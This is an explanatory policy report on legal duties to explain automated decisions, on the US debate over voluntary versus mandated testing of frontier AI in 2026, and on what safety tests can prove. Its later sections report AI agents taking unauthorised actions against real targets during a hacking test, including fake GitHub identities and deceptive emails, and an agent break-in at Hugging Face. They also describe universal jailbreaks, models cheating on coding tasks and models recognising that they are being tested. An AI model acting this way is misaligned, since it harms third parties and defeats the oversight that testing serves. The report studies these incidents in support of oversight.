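The counterfactual is more useful to the applicant, who can see that paying off €3,750 would do as much as a 20% pay rise. The attribution could mislead them, because it puts income first although debt is probably easier to change. It also covers the whole 9-point gap between this applicant and an average one, when this applicant needs only 3 more points. If the lender had recorded the debt wrongly and the true figure was €6,000, the applicant could tell from the counterfactual that a correction would reverse the refusal. They would learn from the attribution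 only that debt had counted against them.

A regulator would often prefer attributions, because the lender chooses which counterfactual to send. Suppose the lender also deducts 4 points from everyone in one poor district. A resident who earns €40,000 and owes €8,000 scores 20 − 6.4 − 4 = 9.6. The lender could truthfully write that another €800 of income would have been enough, without mentioning the district. An attribution against the average applicant, who lives elsewhere, assigns 0 to income, −2.4 to debt and −4 to the district. A regulator with a few thousand such attributions would soon notice the deduction, and could ask whether the lender was using the district as a proxy for ethnic origin.

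Neither explanation shows that the formula is any good. A lender could explain every refusal accurately and still use weights that have nothing to do with who repays. Finding out whether the weights predict repayment requires testing the formula on data from thousands of loans.

### Two judgments on European credit scores

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, contains the best-developed explanation duty. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by a machine if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. If the exemption rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people request "meaningful information about the logic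 involved", which the organisation must normally provide within a month. The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, and legal scholars argued for years about whether the regulation gave people a right to one.

In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the EU's top court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Someone who had been unable to get a loan had asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it calculated their score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. If the court had agreed, only the bank would have had to explain the logic behind the score, which it did not know.

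In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check found that she couldn't afford it. The credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit, which seemed inconsistent with the refusal.

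The Austrian court handling the case appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", but that a complex formula or a description of every step does not satisfy it, because neither is concise and intelligible. However complex its system, the agency must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how.

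The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, as the counterfactual in the loan example does. That would satisfy the applicant who needs to reduce a debt, but the resident of the poor district might receive a short, clear and accurate letter that did not mention the deduction.

Dun & Bradstreet had objected that a fuller answer would reveal trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that makes this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person can see. The court also ruled that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. But the judgment came more than five years after an Austrian court had already ruled in CK's favour,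 in October 2019.

Article 22 covers only decisions made solely by automated means, so a lender can avoid these rules by having an employee genuinely weigh each application. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing that article as part of a wider package, which the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* tracks. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. By spring 2026 a compromise draft among the member states had dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. This package is separate from the AI omnibus that became law in July.

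### Is Article 86 in force?

The EU AI Act extends the duty to decisions that a person helps make. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, an organisation that bases a decision about someone on a high-risk system's output must, on request, give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The leasing industry body Leaseurope notes that credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk. The hiring tool Tamis from the earlier example does too. The article sets no deadline for the explanation, and it applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right.

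It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the omnibus did not postpone Article 86, according to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But it did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for credit and hiring. A rejected loan applicant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of sensitive uses, which already exists. The lender could reply that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so it does not have to explain its decision.

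The exemption for older systems that stay unchanged covers "operators" in the wording that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July, and that term includes organisations that use a system. On that reading, a private lender that keeps an old scoring model unchanged might never owe an explanation under Article 86, although the GDPR would still cover its fully automated refusals.

### The United States and South Korea

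American law has long required lenders to explain credit refusals. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a refusal. It must either state the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them, and it cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from this duty. The duty comes from the regulation itself and would apply without the bureau's guidance. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

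The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to pick the reasons from a scoring system, both of which are attributions. The lender can compare the applicant with all applicants or with those who only just passed, and this choice can change the reasons given. Suppose that in the loan example the applicants who only just passed earned €36,000 and owed €10,000 on average. Compared with them, the refused applicant loses 3 points for income and none for debt, so the lender would give income as the only reason. The applicant would not learn that paying off €3,750 of debt would have been enough to pass. The commentary also lets the lender name a factor without explaining how it hurt the application.

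Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 on jobs, housing, lending, insurance, education, health care and essential public services. If an automated system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the organisation using it has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person can then ask which system it was and what categories of personal data it used, correct wrong data, and request a review by a trained person with authority to change the result. The organisation has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

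The 2024 law would have required organisations to give the main reasons for a decision, but the new one does not. The human reviewer must have access to the main factors behind the system's output, but the law does not require the organisation to share them with the applicant. A rejected tenant might learn that a screening program scored them using rental history and court records, but not which of these counted against them. Federal law will still require lenders to give reasons.

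Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new law. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for enforcement in the first year, assuming it would take 0.4 of a full-time post. The attorney general must finish the detailed rules by 1 January, the day the duties begin. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said it wanted companies to have at least a year to comply after the rules became final. The state had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules. A lawsuit by xAI could also delay the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

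California's new privacy rules start on the same day and give people more information in fewer cases. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains that consumers will be able to ask how a system processed their information to generate its output. But the rules cover only larger businesses and data traders, and only systems that make a significant decision without human involvement. Colorado's law covers organisations of any size and tools that merely influence a human decision.

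South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and loan screening. Companies that develop such AI or offer products based on it must have a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them and an outline of the training data, as far as this is technically possible. An employer that only uses somebody else's hiring tool may therefore escape this duty. The government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea's privacy law does more for individuals, who since March 2024 have been able to ask any organisation to explain a fully automated decision about them.

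| Law | Who must explain, and to whom | What they must explain | When | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The organisation that decides automatically, or a credit agency whose score largely settles the matter, to the person scored | The procedure and principles it actually applied to their data | Normally within a month of a request | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using a high-risk system, to a person it affects adversely | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, with no set deadline | Formally yes, but possibly without effect until December 2027 |
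| US Regulation B | The lender, to a refused applicant | The principal reasons | Within 30 days of a complete application, or of a later request for reasons | Yes |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | The organisation using the system, to a person who receives an adverse decision | The decision and the system's role; data categories on request | Within 30 days of the decision | From 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy rules | A covered business, to a consumer | How the system processed their data, and the outcome | On request | From 1 January 2027 |
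| South Korea's AI Basic Act | An AI business, to people its high-impact system affects | Results, main criteria and an outline of training data | According to the company's own plan | Yes, with a grace period for fines |

### Scores, chatbots and labels

Most of these laws are built around decisions like credit scoring, where a fixed set of facts about one person leads to one result. The lender can change a single fact, run the model again and see whether the result crosses the approval threshold. A chatbot's reply has no such threshold, and the model generates it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. A 500-word reply contains several hundred tokens, each of which depends on everything before it, so a list of the words in the question that most affected any one token would not help the user much.

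The user also often has nothing to contest. If a chatbot suggests a poor recipe or gets a date wrong, the user mainly needs a correct answer or a source to check. The Colorado General Assembly excluded chatbots that nobody markets, configures or intends for important decisions, so long as the terms of use forbid such decisions. A loan officer who pasted applications into a general chatbot and followed its advice would probably lose that exclusion, because the officer intended to use it for a lending decision. The lender would then have to explain any refusal. It could ask the chatbot to explain its advice, but the generated explanation might not describe how the model produced that advice.

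Free text has prompted disclosure rules instead. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Companies must also mark synthetic images, audio, video and text. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) says that providers of generators on the market by that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

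A label is much easier to provide than an explanation because it can be the same for every user and the company does not have to know why the model produced a particular output. It protects people from mistaking a machine for a human or a fake video for a real one, but it would not help the refused borrower much, who may already know that a computer was involved. The notice Colorado requires before a decision is closer to a label, and an organisation can provide it with a prominent sign or link.

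### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies say that explanations would let competitors copy their models. For a simple model, they are right. The letter in the loan example contains two points on the boundary between approval and refusal: an income of €36,000 with a debt of €10,000, and an income of €30,000 with a debt of €6,250. Anyone who knew that the lender used a straight-line formula with only these two inputs could work out the whole rule, which is to approve people whose income exceeds 1.6 times their debt by at least €20,000.

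A commercial model may have hundreds of inputs, so one letter explaining a decision would reveal very little, although a competitor could collect many letters. The EU court's solution is better than a general exemption because someone other than the company decides what has to stay secret. In Colorado, an organisation can decide for itself to withhold a trade secret and need only tell the consumer that it has done so. The consumer cannot sue under the law to challenge this.

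Another worry is that applicants will game a model once they know how it works. This is a problem when they can change an input without changing the risk they pose. If the refused borrower pays off €3,750 of debt, they become a better risk, which is good for the lender. But moving the debt to a relative's name for a month would improve their score without making them any more creditworthy.

The inputs that are easiest to game are often the hardest to justify. Tobias Berg and colleagues, in *On the Rise of FinTechs* (2020), studied customers of a German online shop and found that iPhone users defaulted less often than Android users. The difference was as large as that between customers with a median credit score and those at the 80th percentile. If a lender using this pattern had to explain its decisions, it would have to advise some applicants to shop from a different phone. Many would do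 so, and the pattern would stop predicting defaults. A lender that expects this requirement has a reason to use inputs like debt instead.

Secrecy is easier to justify in fraud detection, because criminals study the checks and adapt to them. Colorado therefore does not require explanations that would compromise legally required programs against fraud and money laundering. But an honest customer flagged by mistake may then get no explanation.

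### Rudin's case for interpretable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations making serious decisions should use models people can follow from the start, such as a short list of rules or a points system, rather than explain complex models afterwards. The lender's formula in the loan example is one such model. Rudin points out that a separate explanation of a complex model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, the organisation could use the explanation instead.

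Rudin rejects the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, calling it a myth for data made up of meaningful facts, such as income or a criminal record. Her main example is COMPAS, which draws on well over 100 items of information. Rudin and her colleagues found that a few rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reached a similar result in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) with a model that used only age and the number of previous convictions. It was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. If his rating had come from a two-factor formula, Rodríguez could have quickly checked whether an error had changed it.

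Rudin also argues more generally that, for many problems, a large number of different models predict about equally well, because the data do not contain enough information to separate them. If the set of good models is large, it probably includes a simple one. Companies have little reason to look for it, since they can charge for a secret formula but not for a simple rule.

The evidence on credit is less one-sided. *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), by Andreas Fuster and colleagues, compared methods on millions of US mortgages and found that machine learning predicted defaults slightly better than a standard statistical model. Even a small gain can be valuable to a large lender. If a better model cut the default rate on 100,000 loans of €10,000 from 3% to 2.9%, there would be 100 fewer defaults, involving up to €1 million in lending, and 100 fewer households in trouble. In the mortgage study,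 however, Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white borrowers to benefit from the more complex model. The case for simple models is weaker still for images and text, where large neural networks outperform them by a much wider margin, although Rudin's group has built interpretable image classifiers.

Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. As a milder alternative, a company selling a black box would have to report how accurate an interpretable model was on the same task. None of the laws in the table requires either. Both would require the company to do some work before it refused anyone, so they would combine an explanation duty with a form of pre-deployment testing. A regulator would also have to decide how much extra accuracy justified using a model that people could not follow.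 That decision would have been easy in the COMPAS comparison, where the two-point difference favoured the simpler model, but a lender whose black box led to 100 fewer defaults would have a reasonable argument for keeping it.

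## The case for voluntary testing and against new mandates

Rudin's reporting requirement would add to the many tests, approvals and disclosures that legislators are already considering. Opponents of new mandates mostly agree that AI companies should test their models, but they don't want lawmakers to specify the tests now. They prefer voluntary testing with help from government experts, and would rely on existing law to deal with any harm.

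President Trump is the most powerful supporter of this approach. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), he linked American leadership in AI to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, appeared with Trump in September to present a voluntary safety agreement and said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the agreement "in many ways a positive step" but said it left questions unanswered.

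### Why not write the rules now?

Supporters of voluntary testing doubt that anyone can test a frontier model well enough to base a law on the results. Trump said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". Even experienced testers have had trouble. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking abilities of two new models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as inventing identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, but its researchers still don't fully understand why the models turned to real targets. A law requiring dozens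 of newer testing firms to run similar experiments by a fixed date might cause more such incidents.

A statute can also keep a poor method in force after engineers have abandoned it. The governance consultant De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, favours a formal review process but warns that compute thresholds become outdated quickly, because better algorithms and further training can add dangerous skills without pushing a model over the threshold. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals that a House task force on AI had made less than two years earlier. This argument is weaker against laws that leave the technical details to a regulator, since an agency can usually revise its rules faster than Congress can amend a statute.

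Delay also harms people who would have benefited from a model. A model that finds software flaws can help a criminal attack a hospital's systems, but it can also help the hospital repair them. Regulators tend to get more blame for approving a dangerous product than for delaying a useful one, because the victims of a delay are hard to identify. Regulators may therefore be too cautious.

Even a review of a few months is long compared with the time between model releases. Trump's draft order would have given the government 90 days to review a model, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. PBS reported that he cancelled the signing planned for 21 May because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. The final order allowed 30 days. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according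 to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026). The two dates are 69 days apart, so a 90-day review of the older model would still have been running when the newer one came out.

Supporters also argue that foreign rivals will keep releasing models while American companies wait for approval. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, warned that limits on American releases could help Chinese companies sell competing models. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said of the president's pro-innovation strategy, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). But a company can train its next model while officials examine the last one, so a month's review hurts its sales more than its technical progress. China also requires official approval before a chatbot reaches the public, although its officials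 mainly check for different things.

The James Madison Institute, a think tank, worries more about political power. If a company can earn nothing from a model until the White House approves it, "an administration can extract concessions from frontier labs". An official might first ask for better security and later for changes to the model's answers about politics. The Center for American Progress, which wants more regulation, raised a similar fear, that this administration could give one party's campaign early access to a new model and deny it to the other's. These fears are a stronger objection to informal approval than to a statutory licence, which a company could defend in court.

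### The June order and the August framework

According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI already had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release, through a programme that began under the Biden administration. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026).

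Trump's June order created a second process and gave security agencies the main role. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to get the model early to protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to these partners, so the public may wait longer than that. Because the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

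On 4 August officials presented the detailed framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The White House had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered.

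Nolan's sources say the framework applies to closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but that nobody has clearly defined either term. Companies are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready to launch. During the review, they would keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access to it and limit their own employees' use of it. That would be a rare restriction on internal deployment, but it would come late, because staff could already have used earlier versions for months.

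Open-weight models seem to fall outside the framework. This spares their developers a review, but customers may prefer closed models that the government has examined. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials also left most open-source developers out of the preview, and that groups on the left and right wanted the framework published. A small company cannot prepare for a review whose rules it has never seen. In this respect, the secret voluntary framework favours large companies much as opponents of mandates expect a licensing law to.

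### The September accord and the December deadlines

After the summer's break-ins, Trump turned to the companies' internal controls. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a document that the White House calls both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

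*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

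The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. SpaceX, which owns xAI, took its place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
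| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the agreement sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The January standards are "internal", so each of the six companies could adopt a different minimum. An auditor could then confirm that a company met its own standard without showing that the standard was high enough.

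### Do companies wait for permission?

At least two leading developers limited access to new models in the summer of 2026 until the government agreed to a wider release. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models, even an Anthropic employee in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut the models off for everyone, according to law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 26 June the department exempted certain partners from the restrictions on Mythos. It removed the restrictions on both models on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The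 shutdown lasted 19 days, by De Mooy's count.

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 before the government asked it to start with selected partners, according to the Center for American Progress. Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

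A White House official has denied that the administration approves releases, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The June order also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Still, "voluntary" is a poor description of what happened, because OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's products off the market and had good reason to expect similar treatment if it refused. These cases don't show that every frontier developer waits for government consent, especially those that publish their models' weights.

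The administration has no general legal power to require approval. Just Security, a legal publication, points out that the president would have needed an existing statute or a new law to create a compulsory licence, and the June order cites no such statute. The letter to Anthropic relied instead on export law, citing a provision that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But the letter covered every foreign person, including a Canadian using the model for ordinary office work.

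It is also doubtful whether answering a question counts as an export. Under American rules, giving a foreigner certain technology inside the United States can count as exporting it to their home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this normally requires the person to receive the technology itself. Fable's users receive answers but never see the weights or source code. The government could reply that a competitor might use many answers to train a copy, a method called distillation. However, the same rule excludes a program's compiled code, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

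The Commerce Department had itself advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the Anthropic restrictions had not gone through a review by other agencies and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Because the department lifted the restrictions a week later, a court might dismiss the case without deciding whether they were legal.

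Several critics of mandates also dislike this system. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Fortune that a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complains that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration. These critics' position is still consistent, but they cannot cite federal practice in 2026 as an example of the voluntary system they want.

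### What compliance and testing cost

Opponents of mandates argue that fixed costs favour large companies. The best-known cost estimates come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act. The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000–7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Verifying compliance could add €3,000–7,500, bringing the total to roughly 5–9% of the system's value.

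The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives funding from technology companies, published a much higher estimate that year of up to €400,000 for a small company with a turnover of €10 million to put one high-risk system on the market. Most of the difference comes from the quality management system (the procedures and records a company uses to control how it builds its products). A study for the Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated that creating one would cost €193,000–330,000, plus about €71,400 a year for maintenance. At the top of that range, set-up and one year's maintenance would cost €401,400. CEPS researchers objected that many companies already had such a system and would not have to pay for a new one.

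The burden would be heaviest for companies with few products and no existing procedures. A €330,000 quality system costs €16,500 per product for a company that sells 20 high-risk products, but a start-up with a single product has to recover the whole amount from that product. A maker of medical devices probably has most of the procedures already, while a new recruitment software company may have none. All these figures are forecasts made before the final text, and the high-risk duties haven't started, so nobody has measured the actual costs. The 2021 proposal also had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so the estimates are of little use for judging a frontier developer's costs.

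Frontier developers rarely publish what they spend on testing, but academic work gives a rough minimum for the simplest part of it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a Princeton-led project, spent about $40,000 to run nine models through nine public benchmarks, or around $4,400 per model. Safety testing costs much more because it also needs specialists in biology or hacking, secure computers and weeks of attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Unless companies disclose their spending, neither side can show how much a legal requirement would add to it.

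The cost of government testing is clearer. The UK's AI Security Institute reported annual funding of about £66 million in 2025, more than five times the $15 million that Rep. Lori Trahan's office cites as CAISI's funding. If developers submitted 20 models a year, CAISI could spend at most $750,000 on each now, or $5 million with the $100 million budget proposed in June. Spending that much on each model would leave nothing for research into better tests.

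A voluntary system needs this money as much as a compulsory one. If test methods are too immature for a law, somebody has to improve them, and the June order could not supply new funds because only Congress can. According to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models days after Trump signed the order. Keeping the results secret can protect details that would help an attacker, but it also prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes in the tests.

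### Promises without penalties

Critics of the voluntary approach point out that it has been tried for a long time. In July 2023, leading developers made the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which included internal and external red-teaming (adversarial testing). They intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered substantially the same issues. More than three years later, Congress has not passed such rules.

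OpenAI was among the companies that made those promises. According to a New York Times report that Duball summarises, the company ignored employees' security warnings months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its executives pushed for faster testing. This shows how easily a company in a hurry can set aside a voluntary commitment, though it does not prove that a legal duty would have prevented the break-in. After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI concluded that voluntary company reports "have proven insufficient" and called for compulsory incident reporting and a power to investigate.

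Trump called the September accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. California's SB 53 may unintentionally make the promised controls enforceable, but only for signatories that write them into their published safety frameworks.

The accord also does not cover companies that didn't sign it, including Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A law could bind every company that operates in the United States, although it would have little effect on a foreign developer whose model weights anyone can download. Each signatory also knows that a careful and expensive audit may put it behind a competitor that didn't sign. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded to such criticism by calling the accord "a start".

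Several companies that would have to obey new rules have asked for them. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework the same month. Even if these requests are partly self-interested, they weaken the claim that binding rules would be unworkable for the leading developers, though not that smaller ones would struggle.

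Opponents of mandates can reply that existing law already punishes harm. Trump's order told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking statute generally requires intent, so it is hard to apply when a model attacks a stranger's server during a test. Civil lawsuits may be more effective. Plaintiffs in a California class action seek to hold OpenAI responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If the claim succeeds, developers will have a financial reason to test more carefully even without a new law. Anthropic has already warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims", because it is unclear which laws apply when a chatbot causes harm.

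## Can testing show that a model is safe?

A court hearing a lawsuit over an AI break-in can examine what the model did and whether the developer tested it carefully enough, but an official deciding whether to allow a release has to predict the model's behaviour, mostly from tests. Testing can prove that a model has a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard, and it can show that a common fault has become rare, but not that a failure will never happen. It is least informative about the rare disasters that most worry supporters of a ban.

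### Four kinds of test

Capability tests measure what a model can do. Testers may give it hundreds of questions with known answers, or let it act as an agent and try to break into a practice network. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers more than 30 models. On a set of tasks related to self-replication, such as obtaining computing power, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The tasks were simplified, so a high score shows only that a model can do them under test conditions. A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the testers may not have drawn out all it can do. When the institute gave one model better tools and instructions, its score on hacking tasks rose by almost ten percentage points.

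In adversarial tests of a model's safeguards, testers pose as attackers and try to get help that the model should refuse to give. If they succeed, the safeguards have a flaw, but failure means only that an attack would take more skill, time or money than they used. The institute found "universal jailbreaks", attacks that work for many kinds of harmful requests, in every system it had tested by late 2025. For biological misuse, its experts needed 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. Some newer models have held up better. The research group FAR.AI tested four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and two withstood every attack it tried. The cost of breaking the four models differed more than a hundredfold, so a regulator would learn more from the cost of an attack than from a pass or fail.

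Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, testers may set a coding task that has no honest solution and see whether the model cheats. If it does, developers know they have a problem. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because the situation may be too artificial or the model may have recognised the test. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) therefore judges such tests partly by how closely they resemble real use and whether the testers checked if the model had recognised the test.

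Trials with human users compare people who have access to a model with people who don't. In one of the UK institute's trials, non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for a virus experiment. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high for those with an AI model as for those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% with the model. Writing feasible instructions is easier than carrying them out.

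These trials come closest to measuring the danger itself. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that evaluations with representative numbers of participants are uncommon, and that realistic ones are often slow and costly. A reassuring result also applies only to people like the participants. A trial in which students gained nothing from using a model for a week would be weak evidence about a trained team that used it for a year.

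### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails with the same probability *f* each time someone uses it. The chance that *n* independent trials all go well is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *f* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost −3. The same rule produced the earlier figure for side effects in a drug trial with 3,000 patients. After 10,000 clean trials, a model could still fail 3 times in 10,000, or 300,000 times in a billion uses. Deployed models process billions of queries a day, while test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

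*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to safety tests of 520 and 2,100 prompts, shown in the first two rows below.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this would allow in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5.7 million |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1.4 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
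| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

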